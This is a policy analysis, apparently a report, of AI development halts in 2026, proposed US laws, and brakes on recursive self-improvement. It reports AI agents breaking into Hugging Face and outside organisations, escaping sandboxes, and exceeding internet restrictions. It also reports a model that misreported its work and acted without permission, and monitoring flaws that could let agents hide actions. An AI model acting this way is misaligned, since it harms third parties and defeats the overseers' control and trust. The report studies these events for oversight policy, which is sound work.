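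ChinaTalk expects a brake on AI research, or a limit on computing, to reduce the American lead but not eliminate it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much computing, so losing chips sets a company back less than it might seem. In the earlier calculation, larger training runs and better methods together gave a 13.5-fold gain each year. At that rate, a company that gave up half its computing would fall back by about three months, which is about half of the lead that ChinaTalk estimates.

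American law could stop domestic rivals, but not Chinese companies, from using a new model for research during its waiting period. If the model went on sale on day 30 of a 90-day wait, a Chinese company with access could start using it for research 60 days before the company that made it.

To avoid this, the government could delay the release as well. ChinaTalk argues that longer delays before release would probably preserve the real gap, and might widen it, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. But customers would also wait longer for access, which removes one of the attractions of a waiting period. The government could instead restrict foreign access. Goldstein reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Such a ban would be hard to enforce if Chinese companies used intermediaries.

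Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a smaller gap in the rule. An American company could use a Chinese open-weight model for research while its own newest model had to wait. This would gain it little as long as the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months, because the company's own previous model would usually be better. If open-weight models came within 90 days of the frontier, they might be better than the company's previous model, and the rule would have to cover them too.

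### Whether export controls could preserve the lead

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and he supports three bills to strengthen those controls. Goldstein says the American lead comes mainly from better access to computing, which China is determined to match. If he is right, tighter controls could offset some of the lead the US would lose under a brake, because Chinese companies would have fewer chips for training models and running research agents.

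Controls would do less to prevent drafting. They don't stop a Chinese company from learning from American models or reading about a new method, and stolen models can run on chips that China already has. ChinaTalk also lists smuggled chips among the ways Chinese companies keep up. The controls would probably preserve more of the lead if they were combined with better security and limits on foreign access.

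Export controls would also have to change under a hard pause that included China. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chip sales between member countries would generally be approved, and sales to everyone else would be refused. China would gain access to chips by joining, as long as inspectors could monitor their use. That access could be a strong incentive to join, but the United States would have to give up a restriction that now protects its lead. If the treaty later collapsed, China would have more chips than before.

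### Acting alone

One country could adopt a brake alone more easily than a hard pause, because it would give up less of its lead and its companies could keep training and selling better models. Even if China did nothing, a brake on American companies would slow recursive self-improvement in the United States.

The same is true for a single company, though its nearest rivals are usually other American companies, not Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, a complete 42-day halt would use up almost half its lead. By the earlier estimates, its 14-day wait would shorten that lead by only two to seven days. This helps explain why a company might accept a brake even if its rivals don't. A law that applied to every American frontier company would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic rivals.

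A brake is easier to verify than a pause only as long as no country depends on another to follow it. Congress could require American companies to keep usage logs and open them to inspectors, without China's consent. But if the American brake depended on China adopting one too, each government would need to know which models the other's companies used for research. Both countries would have to let foreign inspectors into their companies' research systems, where the inspectors might see the methods each side most wants to protect. Inspectors checking a limit on large training runs could learn much more from the chips and would need to see less of the research.

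## What companies have already halted or delayed

When OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in 2026, they chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. No inspector enforced any of these halts, and outsiders usually learned the details afterwards. The halts are still the best practical evidence of what happens when a frontier developer stops part of its work.

None of the companies completely stopped training, research use and release at the same time. The table leaves out Anthropic's 14-day wait and the limits the US government placed on two Anthropic models in June.

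| Halt | Length | Training | Research use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Stopped for those models | Restricted where models could run code or reach the internet | Existing products continued |
| OpenAI, August: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Postponed; smaller runs continued | No separate limit | Existing products continued |
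| Anthropic, August: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Partly stopped | External cyber tests stopped | No halt announced |
| OpenAI, September: its most capable models | 11 days | Stopped | Stopped where models used tools | No halt announced |
| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for this version | More planned on the same base model | No halt announced | Cancelled |
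| Anthropic, November: next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Postponed; smaller research runs continued | Existing models stayed in use | No direct effect |
| Anthropic, autumn: new frontier models | Still in force on 30 November | No direct effect | Full internal deployment of one model delayed | General release stopped |

### OpenAI's August pause

Two separate events led to OpenAI's August pause. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's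 *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. The restriction was for security, but for a short time it had much the same effect as a brake on RSI. It showed that a company can cut its best models off from much of its research almost at once, as it would have to do at the start of a waiting period.

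OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to isolate its research systems better, attack them to find weaknesses and monitor more of its agents' work. The pause seems to have ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and look for more evidence that the models were aligned. It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in early September.

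Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. The delay was far from a hard pause, as OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, all training or any customer products. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The engineers on those projects secured the company's systems instead, with help from AI models.

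Some of the slowdown continued after the pause ended. OpenAI now runs detectors on every token its most capable models produce during training and tests that involve tools, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Even if the company had to add 20% to all its computing, it would be delayed by less than a month, based on the same calculation in which losing half its computing would delay it by about three months.

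### Eleven days in September

Despite the August repairs, an agent training on a search task found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, and used it to query a public chatbot. Users' images leaked as a result, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Other incidents before the pause involved unauthorised access to government websites, according to the same report.

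OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them internally with tools. Of the halts in 2026, this came closest to combining a hard pause with a brake, because the company could neither make those models more capable nor assign them research that required tools. It could still work with less capable models and keep serving customers.

OpenAI also needed AI agents to find out what was wrong, so it had teams of them try to break out of its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs untrusted code. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They did this partly through previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the underlying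 error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. A halt that prohibited every use of agents would have made flaws like these harder to find, which is a good reason to exempt security work.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By then it had repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It did not announce the restart until 23 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That is reassuring, but it does not mean that no route remained.

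METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree that the repairs were good enough.

In an essay published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That is plausible, but they give no figure.

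### The model that OpenAI decided not to release

While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done. She said it also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The interview appears in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

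OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. It hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. The cancellation therefore protected customers from a faulty model without stopping work on its successors. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it already had a recent model to sell, and by late November it had moved on to GPT-6.2.

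Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Companies do have a commercial reason to withhold a product that lies to customers, so this case is weak evidence of whether a company would withhold a dangerous model that customers liked.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first halt of the year drew less attention. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

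The company took a larger step in the autumn by delaying the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standard it wanted to meet before training, and Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times.

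Smaller-scale pretraining research continued in the meantime, so the January run may use better methods than the November run would have. If methods kept tripling in efficiency each year, six weeks of research would make the run about 13% more efficient. This would recover a little of the lost time, though probably less than the figure implies, because Anthropic also moved many of the people who do such research.

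Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. More than 100 others are now following, including some senior technical leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. Before it uses a significant new training method, it will assess whether the method is safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting model.

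The transfers could slow capability research for much longer than six weeks if those employees stay in safety work. They reduce research done by humans, which a brake on RSI would not restrict. But they could also increase Anthropic's dependence on AI. If experienced researchers stop working on the next model while the same number of agents continue, each remaining researcher may have more agents to supervise.

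Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Only the internal delay resembles a brake on recursive self-improvement, because it keeps some staff from using the model in their research. The company may still give selected customers access while general release is paused. Amodei calls these delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

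Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the measures, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's share price is weak evidence because many other things affect it, but the rise doesn't support the idea that a listed company cannot afford a six-week delay.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Rivals kept releasing models. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. On 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic probably wasn't trying to exploit the pause, since OpenAI does not seem to have made it public until later that week. But the timing shows how quickly a rival can gain an advantage while another company is paused.

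After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back models in return. He reasoned that Opus 5.5 had given Anthropic a clear lead among the most capable models, so it could release the smaller Haiku 5.5 and then withhold anything at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or another company caught up. On 4 November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that both companies were still releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

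Customers already had a new Anthropic model when the company halted general releases. Halting then was a smaller sacrifice than it would be for a company whose best product was six months old. The timing does not make the halt insincere, but the real test will come if a rival releases a clearly better model.

Rodriguez argues that a company that pauses alone will fall further behind its rivals as AI takes over research. Today, she says, a company that pauses for a month gives its rivals about a month of extra progress. If a rival had automated all its research, its agents might make several months' worth of progress in that time. By this reasoning, pausing already sets a company back more than it used to. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, it could make as much progress during OpenAI's 11-day pause as it used to make in 22 days.

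### Promises to stop

Both companies have promised to pause, with exceptions for competition. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

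The November delay is consistent with that policy, because Anthropic was arguably ahead when it decided to wait. So nobody has yet seen whether it would delay a training run while behind. Amodei's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely has no condition about rivals, but it covers only that extreme case.

OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable high-risk model without them, subject to the conditions described earlier. In September, Altman took a stricter position, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI also promises to slow or stop developing any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. These statements are hard to reconcile with the exception in its policy, unless the company believes it could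 always relax its safeguards without being reckless.

OpenAI behaved better in 2026 than the exception required. In August, Altman said that the whole field must coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. OpenAI paused again in September. It says it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). One commenter on the forum objected that the August pause covered only some of the training and lasted two weeks.

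Altman wrote in September that "we do not mean 'stopping'" by pacing. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. Westover thinks nobody can yet make this kind of argument convincingly for a dangerous model. Altman told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train AI systems without a strong case that people would keep control of them. If OpenAI applied that standard strictly, it might have to stop for a long time.

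The essay of 30 November goes furthest. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future, and that every frontier company should make the same commitment. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Constantin notes that they do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. 凤凰网 adds that, unlike Amodei, they do not mention a role for government.

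### Whether a longer or shared halt would work the same way

OpenAI could restart within days or weeks because it was mostly waiting for security repairs. Engineers can list the vulnerabilities they have found, fix them and test the result. A hard pause that lasted until researchers knew how to align superintelligence would have no comparable list of repairs. The delay to the largest August run was closer to such a pause, since OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but the company itself decided how much evidence was enough.

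Even the security work was harder than it looked in August. OpenAI needed a second pause within a month of restarting, so an outside body should probably test repairs before a company resumes. Outside testing would have lengthened both pauses, perhaps by more than the 11 days the September pause lasted. It might also have made some of the later repairs unnecessary, although testers can miss flaws too.

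The two OpenAI pauses with a known length add up to 25 days. That is too short to show whether a long halt would make investors stop paying for chips or researchers leave for rivals, or how quickly a company would catch up afterwards. Nobody has published a measurement of how much progress OpenAI lost. The pressure to end a halt would also grow over the years as rivals released better models.

None of these cases was a shared halt, either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's August pauses probably overlapped, but there is no sign that the companies had agreed on them. They stopped different work, and each set its own conditions for resuming. A shared halt would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that Altman and Brockman complain about, so companies might be willing to stop for longer. But they would also need a way to check on each other, and OpenAI had trouble controlling even its own systems.

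Anthropic's January decision will be informative because the company, unlike OpenAI, has no particular incident to address. It has made the start of pretraining conditional on being satisfied with its safety and security. A further delay would show that this condition can hold up a training run the company wants to start. If pretraining begins on schedule, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Anthropic met its standard or had simply planned to wait six weeks.

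## Which limits governments could adopt soon

Companies chose all of these halts themselves. Governments could make a halt or a brake compulsory, but as of early December 2026 no US federal law did. Most proposals before Congress would require companies to disclose more and accept outside audits, or would let officials stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Only a few would limit recursive self-improvement or stop advanced development.

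Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control in January, when any bill that has not passed lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

President Donald Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a bill that every Democrat supported would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, including at least four from Republicans.

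Trump has made clear that he does not want to slow AI. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also said that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, which Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took as a hint that he would not sign new rules. A week later he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests he did not know the word's technical meaning, since he had just told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Whatever he meant by the word, he added that he would not "rein it in".

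### Stopping advanced development

The bill closest to a hard pause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' summary in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

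The pause would therefore end when officials had finished setting up a regulator, whether or not researchers had learned how to align superintelligence. This condition is much easier to judge than those Scher and colleagues suggest for their treaty, but it gives the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president could restart development sooner by setting up the department quickly and appointing people who would write lenient rules, or prolong the pause by leaving the department unfinished.

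The scope of the permanent ban is also unclear. When Sanders and Casar announced their plans on 3 September, they defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. Under the summary they published with the bill, superintelligence must exceed human performance "across most domains" or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. However, the law firm Crowell & Moring gives other criteria in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), including the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a person tries to shut the AI down.

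If any one of those abilities were enough, the ban might already cover existing models, because AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The sponsors' summary treats resisting shutdown and launching unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities that the department would have companies remove, so a company could repair a model instead of destroying it. With prison sentences at stake, Congress would need to make the difference between a banned model and a repairable one unmistakable.

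The bill also contains a brake. Casar says it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The phrase "instead of humans" suggests he means full RSI, not a coding agent that helps an engineer.

Some employees at AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But it faced "long odds" in the outgoing Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and the veto remains an obstacle in the next one. The sponsors also want the United States to seek agreements that would stop superintelligence worldwide, but their summary does not make the American pause conditional on them. China could therefore keep developing AI while American companies stopped.

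Outside Congress, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in the first week of December to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. It is spending at least a million dollars, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. But Congress would have to pass the pause first. A pause bill could be short and quick to write, but it would be harder to pass than most of the laws it was meant to allow time for.

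### Limiting recursive self-improvement

Other Democrats want to target RSI more directly. Ro Khanna, a California representative who also supports the Sanders–Casar bill, plans a Human Control Over AI Act. Crowell & Moring, citing news reports, says it would prohibit models capable of RSI until federal safeguards are in place. Company employees could face criminal penalties for deploying unauthorised systems or disabling safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, has published a framework that would ban both superintelligence and RSI. It defines RSI as AI systems designing more capable ones.

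If Khanna's bill banned models *capable of* recursive self-improvement, rather than only banning *using* models for it, a company might have to stop training a model before it gained that ability. The law could then work much like a hard pause. That would happen sooner if "capable" meant helping to build a successor, as today's models do, than if it meant building one alone.

Amodei's waiting period would restrict use, as a brake should, but it has made less progress in Congress. The Associated Press did not include it among the leading proposals it listed on 4 December, four days after he published the idea. The listed proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports, transparency rules and a "kill switch" that some lawmakers want.

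Proposals to require disclosure are further along. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting her main AI bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for RSI, according to Lau and colleagues. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would require developers to promptly report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", losses of control and failures of critical safeguards. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

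None of this would slow research, but it would help officials prepare for a brake, because they cannot set a sensible cap or check a waiting period without knowing which models do which work. A common reporting rule would show whether Anthropic's 26% is typical of the industry, and auditors could test the figure. Cantwell's wording would need more work, since a company could avoid reporting by saying that its self-improvement was safe.

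### The power to stop a dangerous model

Trahan's main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, introduced on 23 July. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit MIRI's treaty would set on training. Covered developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years would have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and report serious incidents. Those with $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time.

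The bill's real limit on development is an emergency power, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

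Like a waiting period, an order against internal use would immediately stop the company's researchers from using the model. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model out of research for 135 days, longer than the wait Amodei proposes. But a waiting period would start automatically for every significantly better model, while the secretary would have to justify an order against each one.

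That case would be hard to make. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing serious crimes such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Doubling a company's pace of research by using AI would not meet this definition, even if nobody could explain how the company's newest model worked.

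The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a related criticism, that officials would learn about a great deal but could act only on large events. A company would have to report a loss of control or the theft of a model even if nobody was harmed. The attack on Hugging Face would have been reportable, but the commerce secretary would have struggled to show that the agents threatened a billion dollars of damage. Astra would have been an easier case because a model that can break into many well-protected systems by itself could plausibly cause that much damage, though the secretary would still have had to show that the risk was imminent.

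The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million over 90 days. That may not deter a company worth a trillion dollars, but wilful violations would also be crimes, which should matter more to the people running it.

Another weakness of the US House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is that officials could raise its computing threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but not lower it. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about a ninth of that in two years and fall outside the law, although it would be just as dangerous. Congress could fix this by letting officials lower the threshold too.

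The act would also take time to have an effect. Officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the first audits might not begin until early 2028. By comparison, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. The secretary could probably issue emergency orders sooner, because none of the planned rules concerns them.

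The FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that was split into 11 bills to avoid sending a single bill through eight committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and possibly a combined vote in December.

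Lau and colleagues cite a report that he has not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she may go ahead without him. The Democrats would not need him to pass the bill in the House, but losing its Republican author would make it harder to find the Republican votes they need in the Senate.

#### The Senate's unfinished bill

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) spent September negotiating their own version. According to Reuters, they discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test a company's products and demand proof that the company was meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They also considered giving federal courts a role in blocking models the government judged unsafe.

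A duty of care could reach further than the FRONTIER Act, because officials would not need to wait for an imminent catastrophe. But its effect would depend almost entirely on what counted as reasonable care, which Reuters could not establish. If reasonable care meant following usual industry practice, a company could automate its research as fast as its rivals did.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, but their votes and influence will still matter. In November, Cruz said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats disagree about whether to create a special committee for AI, partly because the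 people about to lead existing committees do not want to give up jurisdiction over it.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July. The bill would help enforce an emergency order, but it would not stop a company from training or using the next model before such an incident.

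### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. A model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, before the government could block it. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could do so, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

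| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could stop a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Nearly the same bar, with fewer causes | Failing a safety test, or passing a threshold without adequate safeguards |
| Who could stop it | Commerce secretary, subject to court review | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Government, on the basis of independent tests |
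| Limit on RSI | None of its own | None reported | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
| State laws | Overrides new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides some laws on the same subjects | States "largely free to adopt stronger protections" |

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act set almost the same threshold for casualties and damage. They differ mainly in who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop the model and the company would then challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until a judge ruled. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but would have to weigh technical evidence that the company understood far better than the government did.

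Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents disclosed by leading companies caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The draft bill's test concerns future risk, so the government would not need to wait for such losses, but it probably could not have used the draft to order most of the companies' voluntary halts in 2026. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was dishonest and exceeded its instructions, and neither fault by itself comes close to meeting that test.

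Baker Botts also says that the policy framework behind the draft applies only to companies with very large models. Of these, it exempts companies with both yearly AI revenue of at most $500 million and a yearly AI research budget of at most $1 billion. If the bill includes those conditions, its low computing threshold would do little harm to start-ups.

Amodei's outline, published about a month later, is much stronger. It would let the government block a model that failed its tests even if no catastrophe was imminent, and it adds the waiting period. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but Amodei now says he wants action "ideally at the federal level, with states largely free to adopt stronger protections".

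Charlie Bullock, policy director at the legal research group LawAI, praises the outline but does not trust it. Common Dreams quotes him saying that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, its own, and that this bill did not attempt any of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. This overstates the case, because the draft bill would require outside evaluators, safety plans and incident reports. But he is right that it leaves out the measures that would slow AI development. Bullock believes Anthropic's leaders now regard the draft as a mistake, though he finds that explanation implausible. When the company confirmed that it was circulating the draft, a spokesperson called the policies "sensible".

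Bullock proposes a fair test in which someone writes the bill the essay describes and asks Anthropic to support it publicly. Amodei has promised to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities. If Anthropic then lobbied for a weaker bill, lawmakers would know not to rely on the essay.

### What the government could already do in June

The government can sometimes restrict a model without a new law. In June 2026 it used export controls, which limit the technology that may go to foreign countries and citizens, against Anthropic's two newest models. Access to both stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. The 19-day interruption was longer than either of the two OpenAI pauses whose length is known.

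This showed that officials can act fast. They did not need a vote in Congress, and they did not have to prove that anyone was about to die, which the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both require. It also showed that a government order can interrupt a leading AI company's business without shutting the company down.

Export controls are a poor tool for either a pause or a brake on recursive self-improvement. They govern who may receive a technology, not whether an American company may train a better model or let an existing one do research. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, so an order might keep some of a company's foreign researchers away from a model. But their American colleagues could still use it to run thousands of agents. A rule designed for this purpose would restrict the research itself, regardless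 of who does it.

How the government uses this power also depends on the president. Trump could restrict a model again tomorrow and lift the restriction just as easily, and he opposes slowing American companies. Anthropic's draft might limit his options, because it would let only the Commerce Department suspend a model and would require the department to go to a judge. The FRONTIER Act also makes its emergency orders the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, though controls imposed for other reasons might still be allowed.

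Export controls, however, are the only kind of AI limit that Congress could pass within weeks. A scandal at the chip company Nvidia has strengthened support for adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support this. According to The National, Amodei backs three of the proposals: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. They would slow AI development in China but not at American companies. They could still make a later American brake easier to accept, because Chinese companies would have fewer chips with which to catch up.

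### Voluntary promises and state laws

The federal government otherwise relies on promises. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House Accord with Trump, which deals mostly with having internal and external auditors assess safety. The Associated Press reports that it did not rule out future regulation, although Trump has encouraged "self-policing". An auditor under the accord might discover that a company was handing too much research to its newest model, but could not make the company stop.

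Trump had taken a similar approach in June, when he signed an executive order on AI cybersecurity under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days for this, but the final order cut the period to 30 days and expressly rejected compulsory licences, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Even a compulsory 90 days would not have been a brake on RSI, because the developer's own researchers could have used the model in the meantime.

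States have gone further than Washington, though mainly on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act's original clause on state law was aimed at these three. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states exceed it. Trahan has since moved towards their position. On 19 November she published a summary under which more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

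A state could also try to adopt a waiting period before Congress does. The original FRONTIER Act would override state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A waiting period is none of these, so it might survive. The much broader Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, which would almost certainly cover a rule on using one model to build the next. Which of these two clauses is chosen may therefore matter more for a brake than anything else in either text.

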